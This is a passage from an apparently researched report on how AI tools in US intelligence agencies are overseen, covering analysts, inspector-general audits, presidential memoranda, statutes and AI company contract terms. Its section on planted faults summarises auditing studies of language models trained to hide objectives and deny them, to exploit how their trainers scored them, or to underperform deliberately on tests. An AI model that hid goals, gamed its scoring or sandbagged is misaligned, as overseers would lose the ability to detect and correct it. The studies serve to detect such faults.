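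Participants always gave their own answer first, so the design could not test what Kahn and colleagues call errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Hobbs gives no answer before seeing the output of a tool that has already discarded nearly 10 million records.

There is less evidence from intelligence analysts themselves. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a British research group, consulted people in the field for its report *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*. According to UKAuthority, the report found that machine learning could help analysts sort and prioritise large amounts of data, but that much depended on the analyst's expertise. It also advised anyone introducing such tools to understand how analysts really work. The foreword to another CETaS report, on AI and strategic decisions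 (2024), argues that bias, robustness and source validation matter as much for AI as for traditional sources.

Consultations are a good way to learn what analysts worry about, but they can't measure how many faults analysts miss. The advice on validating sources is also hard to follow inside a compartment, where the agency may be hiding the source from the analyst.

### Searching for planted faults

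An auditor can detect more from outputs than a busy analyst can, because the auditor can choose questions designed to expose a fault. Researchers measure how well this works by planting a fault in a model and asking someone to find it.

In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its trainers scored it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different kinds of access searched for the objective and three found it. Four teams are too few to show how much the access mattered, since some auditors are better than others. In another 2025 exercise, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that had learned to deliberately do badly on tests.

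*AuditBench* repeats the idea on a larger scale, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to admit it. An AI investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied fragments of text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format, and it still required only outputs. Tools that read the model's internal calculations helped less. On the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

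One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this. The investigator did far better by making the model write the user's side of conversations, because the invented users often mentioned Anthropic. The investigator then tested prompts in which users claimed different employers, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. An analyst who wasn't at Anthropic would never have seen the behaviour, and she couldn't have made the model write the user's side through her interface.

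The clearest successes in finding flaws from outputs alone come from smaller, simpler models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor such as old age, and some added a sudden jump in risk that made no medical sense. GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A program that the researchers wrote for this task found all 24 flaws.

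A companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), gave the auditor either the weights of a small network or only its predictions, and the auditor did equally well with both. One network was trained on records that undercounted deaths among older women farmers, and the auditor found the affected group in all six attempts. Someone who can ask thousands of questions and compare the answers can detect skew across groups, which Hobbs can't see in her daily work.

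These studies count against the view that auditors always need to see inside a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) states that view in its title. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, with fewer risks than deeper access, and leaves open when an auditor needs more. The newer experiments fit this position well, because an agency could let an auditor query a model without handing over its weights.

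But the auditors in the stroke study had more than outputs. Their instructions gave the meaning of all 25 inputs, the kind of model, the type of patient and the training period, so they knew a good deal about the mechanism. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can cover its possible inputs in the same way.

Queries also show what a model does, but not whether it is right. The stroke auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% of them held up in later patients. The researchers could test 1,089 of its complaints, and 60% failed their standard. Most of those that failed described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described features that weren't in the model at all. If Hobbs sent the engineers ten complaints and six failed when checked, the engineers might soon stop reading them. Someone with access to the model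 has to check which complaints are valid.

Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, built medical models with biases about sex, age and race, such as giving Asian patients lower doses. They tested for each bias by changing only that detail in a patient's description. How often an investigator found the bias depended partly on how much the training had damaged the model's other abilities. A high success rate in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many faults an auditor would find in an agency's own model.

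### Doctors and their drugs

Supporters of strict need-to-know can reply that people often rely on things they don't understand. Doctors prescribe paracetamol although scientists still debate exactly how it relieves pain. They watch whether the patient gets better and change the treatment if not. An analyst can judge a tool by its results in the same way, without knowing which companies supply its data.

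An analyst who uses the tool also knows her subject better than the tool's engineers or auditors do. A specialist in Gulf shipping may notice that a port is too shallow for the freighter described in a summary, while a statistician would see only that the summary is fluent and well sourced. Users also work under real conditions, including some that testers did not anticipate. For example, NSA analysts noticed the irregularities that led the agency to delete its call records in 2018. Giving every user the details of a tool would expose more secrets to a future spy, and those details might not have helped the NSA analysts.

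This is a good argument against telling everyone everything, but it doesn't justify judging tools by results alone, because doctors don't judge drugs that way. A doctor who can't explain how paracetamol works still knows its ingredients, safe dose and common side effects, and which patients should avoid it. For an AI tool, test results and known failures are mechanism knowledge, and a compartment may keep them from Hobbs.

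Other people know much more about the drug than the doctor. The manufacturer knows how it made each batch, and regulators examine the trials before anyone can sell it. Regulators also collect reports of side effects from many doctors, because a single doctor can't detect some harms. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that patients taking it had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo. Many older people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect the drug.

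Secrecy rules in intelligence agencies can unintentionally keep users from recognizing a recurring fault. Suppose a fault in a translation tool appears once in 10,000 uses, and 500 analysts each use the tool 20 times a day. The fault appears about once a day, and anyone who received all the reports would see a pattern within a couple of weeks. But if the analysts are divided equally among ten compartments whose members may not discuss their work with outsiders, each compartment sees the fault only about once every ten working days, usually on a different analyst's screen. A single analyst would see it about once in two years and would probably blame a badly typed message.

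An agency could fix this by letting analysts report the type of error without the secret text that produced it. The resulting list of blind spots would be very useful to an adversary trying to evade the tool, so the agency would have to protect it. But a few people with access to every compartment's reports could maintain the list, which would be a much smaller risk than briefing 500 analysts on how the tool works.

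### When users make good overseers

Machine translation in an office with several fluent speakers is close to the ideal case for catching errors. The error is in the text, a colleague can check it against the original within minutes, and right answers are common enough for a modest sample to be informative. The analyst also loses nothing by disagreeing with the software. If she has to clear a hundred documents by noon or justify every disagreement with the tool, she will catch fewer errors, however good her Arabic is.

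Users of a tool that ranks rare targets need help from people who know how it works. Engineers can add solved cases to the data and show analysts how many the tool finds. They can break down the results for users by group and region, repeat the test on a schedule, and announce each update with a note on what got worse. Most of this reveals little about sources. Hobbs could learn that her tool finds half of known smugglers overall but only a tenth of those on fishing boats, without learning which phone company supplies the records.

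Her reports also have to reach someone who can compare them with reports from other compartments and has the authority to suspend the tool. Even then, Hobbs can't tell whether the agency was entitled to the records behind her list. Only someone who can inspect the system directly can determine that.

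## What inspectors general and committees have found about intelligence AI

Inspectors general can see work that is hidden from others because the law entitles them to access their agencies' records and staff. In November 2019, the inspector general of the intelligence community, who oversees ODNI and matters that involve several agencies, reported that their own office had chosen AI as a subject for review. According to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019), the office had also "begun exploring" a group for inspectors general from different agencies to discuss AI.

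The public can read the full text of some of the audits that followed, but only a short summary or the title of those that are secret.

### The NSA evaluation

On 17 August 2020 Randolph Stone, an assistant inspector general at the Defense Department, told the NSA that his office would assess how the agency was integrating AI into signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of communications. He ended the evaluation on 1 July 2021 and restarted it on 6 August jointly with the NSA's own inspector general. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Announcement of the Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration* (2021) includes all three memos, which contain no explanation of why he ended the first evaluation. A joint team had clear advantages because the NSA's inspector general already had staff inside the agency and the Pentagon's office was independent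 of it.

The two offices issued their report on 17 October 2022, 26 months after the first memo. The web page for the Department of Defense OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists it as classified. The page also points to a copy in the office's Freedom of Information Act reading room, but no released text seems to be in circulation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT six weeks after the report, so the evaluation predates most of the language models that agencies now use.

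The public knows the findings mainly from a short summary in the NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023). The evaluators found that the NSA had taken steps to integrate AI but needed to improve its inventory of AI tools and its requirements for documenting them. They also found that the reports Congress required from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center could be improved. They made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Defense Department.

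Other oversight depends on the inventory. An AI tool missing from it could escape review by lawyers and auditors, as one of the NSA's phone-records databases did until 2009. Poor documentation makes it hard for a lawyer to find out what data a model was trained on once the engineer who knew has left. How serious either problem was is not clear from the summary. The inventory may have omitted important tools, or different offices may just have filled in the same form differently.

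### The questions Congress set

In December 2022 Congress ordered audits across the intelligence agencies. *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (2022), part of that year's intelligence law, gave every inspector general responsible for an intelligence agency two years to answer three questions and brief the committees on the answers:

1. What has the agency done to develop, buy, adopt and maintain AI that improves intelligence "in a timely manner", and how far does this follow the intelligence director's policies and principles?
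2. How far has the agency carried out the law's other provisions on new technology?
3. What administrative or technical barriers stand in the way of "accelerated adoption"?

The first question partly addresses safety, because the policies it refers to cover accuracy, documentation and whether auditors can check a system. But an inspector general could answer all three questions without finding out how often a single tool was wrong or whether an agency was entitled to the data behind it. The third question, about what slows an agency down, also implies that faster adoption is desirable, although careful reviews can cause delays just as old computers can.

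The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Fact Sheet on FY23 Intelligence Authorization Act* lists "Ensuring Successful IC [intelligence community] Adoption of Emerging Technologies" among the law's major themes. An earlier House version, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), had a section with the same title as section 6721, as well as sections on reducing barriers to AI contracts and measuring how many people used the AI software that agencies bought.

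Congress had good reason to worry about slow adoption. Agencies collect far more than people can read, and in 2009 poor database searches helped a bomber board a flight to Detroit. An inspector general who asks about adoption also has to find out which tools exist, which is useful whatever the reason for asking. But the law required auditors to review AI at every intelligence agency without requiring them to test any of the tools.

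### The FBI's ethics council

The fullest public report is the Department of Justice OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024), which covers the FBI and a small part of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Office of National Security Intelligence.

The FBI set up an AI Ethics Council in November 2021. When a project moves from research into planning, its team submits a form describing the tool's purpose, benefits, risks, privacy effects and monitoring plans. The council meets the team and decides by majority vote. If the council approves the tool, the chief information officer adds it to an inventory. A team that can't show that its tool meets the requirements must revise its plan or drop the tool.

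From January 2022 to July 2024, the council approved 20 tools, taking an average of 40 days each. Another 17 were still waiting in July 2024. They had waited an average of 173 days, and one had waited 302. The council approved only one tool in the first seven months of 2024. Because the White House was issuing new rules on AI, the FBI had paused all but urgent reviews that year and planned to resume the rest in January 2025.

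The auditors listed the backlog among the barriers to adoption in response to the law's third question. They were right that a ten-month wait is a problem, especially when nobody is reviewing the tool for most of that time. But 40 days of review doesn't look excessive for a tool that may affect criminal investigations. The audit mentions no rejections and gives no evidence on whether the reviews were thorough. The auditors noted that they had not comprehensively reviewed the council's process, so the 20 approvals show that the council was working but not whether it was catching problems.

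According to an FBI official, the council's review originally exempted tools on national security systems, the computers used for intelligence work. The FBI decided to include those tools because it expected President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI to require it. That memorandum is no longer in force, and the public record doesn't show whether the FBI still sends those tools to the council.

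### AI that nobody declared

The FBI was preparing its first inventory to cover every use of AI, including those on national security systems. In March 2024 it asked its offices to report any system that used computer vision, and in August it asked about all other AI. In November it sent a detailed questionnaire to the people who had replied.

This method can find only the AI that people know they have. FBI staff told the auditors that companies may build AI into ordinary products without disclosing it. The bureau can't be certain whether a product contains AI unless the seller provides a software bill of materials (a list of the program's components), and few sellers do. FBI staff could therefore unknowingly use AI that the council hasn't reviewed.

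Suppose the FBI buys a program that stores interview recordings, and an update adds a model that summarizes each one. The official responsible for the program truthfully says she knows of no AI in it. The AI inventory is then wrong even though everyone cooperated, and an inspector general who relies on it will miss the tool, just as the FBI's auditors missed searches made with the participants filter.

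An FBI official was also concerned that sellers don't have to get independent tests of the models in their products. The bureau has partly solved this for facial recognition by working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, to test how accurate some products are. Testers can give a product photographs of known people and count its mistakes without knowing the company's trade secrets, but they do need to know that the product contains facial recognition.

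### A tool vetted elsewhere

The DEA's intelligence office used a single AI tool, which sorted and summarised foreign open-source reporting on drugs. Another intelligence agency, outside the Justice Department, had built and vetted it. The office told the auditors it had no plans to develop or buy its own.

Borrowing a tool makes sense for a small office, because the owner probably has more engineers and the DEA's staff can look up a foreign news report if a summary seems odd. But borrowing separates the users from the people who know how the tool works. The Justice Department's inspector general oversees the DEA but not the agency that built the tool, and the builder's inspector general has little reason to find out how the DEA uses it. The audit doesn't name that agency or describe how it vetted the tool.

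The auditors mainly criticized the office for using too little AI. Its staff reviewed thousands of investigative reports a month and wrote about 800 intelligence products without automation. They had no backlog, but the auditors thought AI could save them time and recommended a study of what the office needed. The office had already looked for such tools but failed to get funding, because the DEA preferred to pay for software that the whole agency could use.

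### Waiting for the intelligence director

The auditors checked 15 provisions of the 2022 law. The DEA's office had met four and the FBI three. Ten of the remaining provisions, including those on training, buying commercial software and certifying computer systems, could not be met until ODNI acted. For one of the ten, the FBI and the DEA had sent ODNI information about their staffing needs. Officials in the intelligence community inspector general's office confirmed in August 2024 that ODNI had not acted on the other nine.

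Agencies other than ODNI were responsible for some of the delays. Each agency had to send Congress a report on its use of AI by 21 June 2023. By September 2024, 15 months later, neither the FBI nor the DEA's office had sent one. The FBI blamed changes in the management of its AI programme, work on its computer systems and the need to adapt to a presidential order on AI. It gave the auditors a draft in November.

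When ODNI asked about gaps in expertise, the FBI cited a lack of technical understanding of generative AI and deep learning as they applied to its work. FBI staff told the auditors that private companies paid more and that many people with the right skills couldn't pass a background investigation. The shortage also makes AI harder to check, because the FBI needs people who understand the technology to question the companies selling it.

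The audit is valuable because it describes procedures and gives dates and numbers that an outsider can question. But the auditors relied on interviews and documents and didn't run any AI tool. Their five recommendations concern studies of what the agencies need, overdue reports, and authority to sign research agreements.

### The NSA's one sentence

The NSA's inspector general answered the same three questions. The entire public finding is one sentence in the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which describes the NSA's system for governing AI as "still evolving" and reports that the auditors found ways to strengthen AI governance and oversight.

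The same document reports that an NSA employee claimed 299.5 hours on false timesheets, at a cost of $25,970. The inspector general can publish that because it would not help an adversary learn what the NSA can intercept. A list of weaknesses in the agency's AI could help someone evade it, so much of the audit probably needs to stay secret. But the audit's published finding is so general that it would fit almost any organisation. Without describing any tools, the office could have disclosed how many recommendations it made, as it did in 2023, or whether the inventory problem from the earlier evaluation had persisted.

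The longest public accounts tend to come from intelligence offices with little or no AI. The Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) gives its main finding about the department's intelligence office in its title. The Department of Energy OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) is also public, and FedScoop's *Watchdog says DOE needs to improve data analytics* reports that the inspector general wanted the department to start introducing AI in its intelligence office. The shortest account came from the NSA, which was already using machine learning on phone records in 2012. The published audits alone would therefore suggest that the main problem with intelligence AI was having too little of it.

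### Maven and the 2026 follow-up

On 10 February 2026 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA issued a classified report assessing how effectively NGA had integrated Maven, its computer vision programme, into its work and supplied it to the military. According to the unclassified summary in the NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the agency had made "significant progress" and followed Pentagon policy.

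They also found that NGA had no formal process for deciding which Maven capabilities to develop first, or for standardising and maintaining them. They recommended a written process with milestones, a maintenance plan and a way for users to submit requests and have them ranked. This could help analysts indirectly. If Maven often mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers, the analysts who notice need someone to report it to, and that person needs a way to prioritise the repair over new features.

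The summary gives no error rate. The evaluation covered integration and supply, so "significant progress" may mean only that many more people were using Maven, whether or not it was accurate.

NGA's inspector general listed AI among the agency's main challenges in November 2025. In March 2026, the office had 14 unfinished projects. Three had classified objectives, and none of the 11 with public descriptions was specifically about AI. Two of those 11 could still find problems that affect AI, because they examine the software supply chain and the reliability of imagery data from foreign partners. A September 2025 recommendation that NGA remove unauthorised software from its networks or check it for security flaws was also still open. It is unclear from the public description whether any of that software contained AI.

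In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office now also uses the name Department of War, began a review of open recommendations from five earlier reports, according to the Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). Two of the reports are about quantum technology, and one is a public report on the Pentagon's central AI office. The Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) announced that the office was behind schedule in some of its work. The other two reports are classified: the Maven report and an August 2023 evaluation of how defence intelligence agencies use human language technology, which includes machine translation.

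The memo suggests that at least one recommendation about language tools was still open after almost three years, during which language models had become a standard part of the agencies' work. The 2022 evaluation of the NSA isn't on the list, perhaps because the agencies had carried out its recommendations or because the NSA's own inspector general was tracking them.

### What an outsider can infer

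The public summaries of classified audits support some conclusions, but fewer than their wording suggests.

| Public statement | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA has taken steps to integrate AI | The agency was using or introducing AI in signals intelligence by 2022 | How many tools it had and what they did |
| The NSA's inventory and documentation need improvement | Auditors looked at the records and found faults | Whether any missing or poorly documented tool broke a rule |
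| NGA made "significant progress" with Maven | More analysts and commands could use it | How often it was wrong |
| The agency agreed with the recommendations | Managers accepted the advice | Whether they followed it |
| A recommendation is still open | The inspector general isn't yet satisfied | Usually, what the recommendation was |

The NSA agreed to every recommendation its inspector general made in the six months to March 2025. At the end of that period it had 228 open recommendations, the oldest from a report dated 31 March 2011. The public list identifies each one only by date and code, so readers can't tell what problem has gone unresolved for 14 years.

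The number of recommendations is also a poor measure of how serious the findings are. NGA's inspector general reported 39 new recommendations in the six months to March 2026. Nearly all concerned the agency's accounts, but the one about Maven may matter more than all the others combined.

Auditors may have examined subjects that the summaries omit. The classified Maven report may contain error rates for every type of vehicle, and the NSA audit may describe a serious violation. The summaries therefore can't prove a critic's claim that nobody tests the tools or an agency's claim that its tools work. They do show that people from outside the engineering team examined how the agencies manage AI and found something to improve each time.

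### Access without a login

The inspector general of the intelligence community is legally entitled to direct access to any information needed for the job, regardless of classification or compartment. But Christopher Fox, who holds the post, explains in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) that his office has no technical means of reaching most records held outside ODNI, so staff have to ask the agency concerned for them.

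The people who retrieve the records sometimes work for the subject of the investigation or closely with him. Fox warned that this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction" and reported substantial delays between October 2025 and March 2026, with the details in a classified version. The NSA's inspector general reported in 2023 and 2025 that the agency had not tried to restrict or delay access. The two accounts can both be true, because the NSA's inspector general works inside one agency and Fox's office has to obtain records from many.

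AI makes this arrangement harder to rely on. Auditors who ask for a contract will know whether it has arrived, but if they ask for a month of a model's prompts and answers, they can't easily tell whether an engineer has left out a day or whether the system failed to record some users. To check, they need to see the logging system.

Fox also wants Congress to let him set binding procedures when several inspectors general have authority over the same matter, and name one of them to lead. Currently, if they can't agree who should investigate, the question goes to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department involved. The change could matter in cases like the DEA's borrowed tool, where neither inspector general has a natural reason to examine both how the tool works and how the DEA uses it. Fox has an interest in the proposal because it would give him more power over his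 colleagues, but he asked for authority over procedures and deadlines, not over their conclusions.

### Removals and vacancies since 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. Storch had been the NSA's inspector general during the joint AI evaluation, and his Pentagon office had announced in November 2024 that it was carrying out a series of reviews of military AI. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. In September 2025 federal judge Ana Reyes ruled the dismissals unlawful. She declined to reinstate Storch and the seven others who had sued, partly because the president could dismiss them again after giving notice.

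The intelligence community's inspector general, Thomas Monheim, had also left by the time his office issued its *Semiannual Report* (2025), which covers the six months to March 2025. An acting inspector general signed it. The NSA's vacancy, however, began before President Trump returned to office. Kevin Gerrity had been acting inspector general there since Storch moved to the Pentagon in December 2022.

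The dismissals didn't stop the work on AI. The Pentagon's office finished the Maven report and began the follow-up on old recommendations after Storch had gone. Randolph Stone, who signed the first memo about the NSA in 2020, also signed the June 2026 memo, which suggests that experienced staff can keep this work going under different leaders. The offices may still have become more cautious about what they investigate, since an inspector general who has watched colleagues lose their jobs without explanation has a reason to avoid embarrassing the White House. The public can't tell whether this has happened, because it doesn't see the audits that an inspector general decides against.

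PCLOB was affected more severely. It held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024, and the following January President Trump removed three of its members. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Ed Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had handled the NSA's phone-records violations in 2009, ruled their removal unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order in July.

The board's 2026 explanation of the participants filter shows that one member and a capable staff can still examine software closely. But a one-member board can't produce a dissent like the one LeBlanc wrote on XKEYSCORE.

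### What the committees have done

Section 6721 gave the committees three sources of information on AI. It required each agency to report on its own efforts, the inspectors general to brief the committees on their audits, and the Director of National Intelligence to report every year on the agencies' progress in adopting AI. The director's reports must describe the AI systems each agency adopted that year and assess how well the agencies complied with policy. The law allows the director to classify these reports, so committee members should have far more detail than the public, although agencies such as the FBI and the DEA didn't always deliver it on time.

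The clearest example of an audit leading to legislation comes from ODNI, where Fox says his office's discussions with Congress about the agency's use of AI led to several new provisions in the intelligence law for fiscal year 2026. The committees also write classified instructions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51*, on that year's bill, has a classified annex with detailed budget recommendations. Another classified instruction is publicly known only because Fox mentioned it. In February 2026, Congress used a classified annex to a different law to require that the defence spending subcommittees receive Fox's reports at the same time as the intelligence committees do.

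In open session, members have learned more about how widely agencies use AI than about how well it works, as in NGA's testimony on Maven. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and will then choose hearing subjects and be able to issue subpoenas. They will still need cleared staff who understand the tools, and the executive branch will still control many of the records.

The new chairs will also have to decide whether to repeat the audits. Section 6721 required only one round, and the last of the director's four annual reports is due on 23 December 2026, less than two weeks before the new Congress meets. If members order another round, they could have the inspectors general test a sample of tools and report how often each was wrong.

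## Rules and contracts for AI in intelligence agencies

An inspector general's right to see an agency's records is of little use if the records are poor. What an agency writes down about its AI, and who gets a copy, depends on presidential memoranda, ODNI policies, statutes and contracts with AI companies. Most of these have changed since late 2024.

### The 2020 principles

In July 2020 ODNI published six principles of AI ethics for the intelligence agencies, with a longer framework for applying them. The principles commit agencies to follow the law, be transparent and accountable, stay objective and equitable, keep human judgment central, make AI secure and draw on scientific research. They commit agencies to be transparent with the public only as far as security allows.

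The framework consists mostly of questions for people who buy, build or use AI. The questions cover a tool's purpose and limits, its training data, its test results and the differences between its versions. ODNI encouraged staff to document their answers, which would help whoever took over the tool, but called the framework a guide, not a checklist. Staff did not have to write anything down or send their answers outside the programme. However, Congress ordered audits in 2022 that required inspectors general to report on how far agencies followed the principles.

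### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024 President Biden made many of these practices compulsory through the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and a companion framework. The framework covered AI in national security systems, which are the government's intelligence and military computers. These systems are exempt from many ordinary federal technology rules, including those on AI.

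The framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons, or circulate an intelligence report based only on AI output without warning the reader.

Stricter procedures applied to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger people's rights, their safety or national security. One example was classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could affect their liberty or job. Another was using AI alone to produce a finished intelligence report, which the CIA reportedly did in 2025.

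For each high-impact use, the agency had to write an assessment of the tool's purpose, benefits, data and risks. It had to test the tool in realistic conditions, have it evaluated by people who had not built it, and keep monitoring it after deployment. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or privacy or seriously impede critical operations. The officer could then renew the waiver.

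Agencies had to send a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI uses to the president's national security adviser, so its main reader worked for a White House that was also urging agencies to adopt AI faster. Civil liberties officials inside each agency had to report to the agency's head on their oversight of AI, and publish what secrecy allowed.

ODNI did issue its planned intelligence directive on AI, which created the central register of models and the rules on labels and periodic tests.

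### What remained after June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the companion framework. If so, the presidential requirements for high-impact assessments and inventories have ended, and agencies no longer need waivers from them.

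The 2020 principles probably remain in force, because ODNI published them during Trump's first term, four years before the guidance he rescinded. The status of ODNI's directive is less clear, because it draws on the Biden memorandum and a lawyer could call it associated guidance. But Trump also told agency heads to update their existing policies, which implies that some of them still apply, and a 2022 statute requires the intelligence director to have policies on AI. The directive most likely stands until ODNI replaces it, except where it depends on the rescinded rules.

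The new memorandum requires testing and evaluation only in general terms. It forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The last ban adds little, since the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. The memorandum leaves the details to later documents, including a governance policy with reporting requirements, due by 3 September 2026, and standard testing methods, due a month later. It is unclear whether officials met those deadlines. A further annex is classified. The public text defines "AI incident response", which includes dealing with malfunctions and data leaks, but never uses the term again, though the annex may.

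In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The White House replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that Biden's memorandum was outdated and burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the new memorandum as part of a more cautious approach than the administration took in 2025.

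EPIC is right about the public text, which contains nothing as specific as the old list of high-impact uses. But the governance policy is supposed to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and those rules require impact assessments and testing before agencies use high-impact AI. A strong policy could therefore restore much of what the June memorandum removed.

### What Congress put into law

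The Senate Intelligence Committee had tried to put the rules for high-impact AI into law. Its report on the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a section that would have set requirements consistent with Biden's memorandum. The final law, part of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), has no such section, so it did not preserve the rules when President Trump rescinded the memorandum less than six months later.

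The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* orders agencies to follow the directions in both committees' reports. This does not put the missing section into effect, because the Senate report only summarises that section and gives no separate direction on high-impact AI.

Two other proposals about understanding how AI tools work are missing from the law's AI provisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 5167* (2025) had a section on policies for training AI models with classified data. The Senate committee wanted to clarify that evaluating a model's training data should not determine whether an agency's use of the model counts as "collection", a legal term that can trigger limits on handling Americans' information. An agency would have a reason not to examine the data if doing so could create new legal duties.

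The law requires each agency head to track how well the agency's AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. It does not require anyone to send the results to Congress, though committee members can ask for them. The heads of six organisations, including ODNI, the CIA and the NSA, must also measure how successfully they have adopted new technology and brief the intelligence and appropriations committees on the results by 18 December 2026.

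The intelligence community's chief AI officer must also set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common tasks such as machine translation and recognising objects in images. This could be one of the law's most useful provisions, because an inspector general could compare two agencies' translation tools on the same test. Congress set no deadline for the standards. The law also requires ODNI to apply its AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models on classified networks, so agencies can't easily avoid the policies by using a commercial model.

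Agencies must adopt policies to share the models they commonly use, including their weights, as far as the protection of sources and methods allows. Sharing saves money, but the law does not expressly require an agency that shares a model to share its test results too. The DEA's intelligence office was already relying on another agency's vetting of the only AI tool it used.

The bills for 2027 would give the committees more information. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026), the intelligence director would have to report any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it. The director would also have to review how agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes, and require labels on AI outputs that inform those choices. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark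 Kelly's office, credits him with leading measures on transparency and on potentially lethal decisions.

Another section concerns AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. The chief AI officer would review whether the systems that control access to information are adequate for these agents. If Hobbs asks an agent to investigate a freighter, it might search six databases, and someone has to decide whether it should have only her access or separate access of its own. An agent with broader access than Hobbs could give her secrets from a compartment she has never been admitted to.

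The House committee approved its own version on 20 July 2026. In a House Intelligence Committee (2026) press release, its chairman said the bill had a strong focus on "the global AI race". Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that it would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, a post that existing law already mentions, and give the community's inspector general new powers. The 2026 intelligence act passed as part of the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill for 2027 and a Senate committee had approved another version.

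### Limits set by AI companies

Contracts are a second source of rules. In 2024 Anthropic published an exception to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use its models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but kept its ban on domestic surveillance. A company can enforce a term like this only if it knows how the customer is using the model, and on a classified network it normally can't see analysts' questions. It can still train the model to refuse certain requests, negotiate for cleared staff to work alongside the users, or threaten to end the contract.

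The limits of this approach became public in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over private industry for national defence. In *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Grantham-Philips (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

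Pentagon officials said they had no interest in illegal mass surveillance, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. Agencies can buy some records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life, so large-scale surveillance could be lawful.

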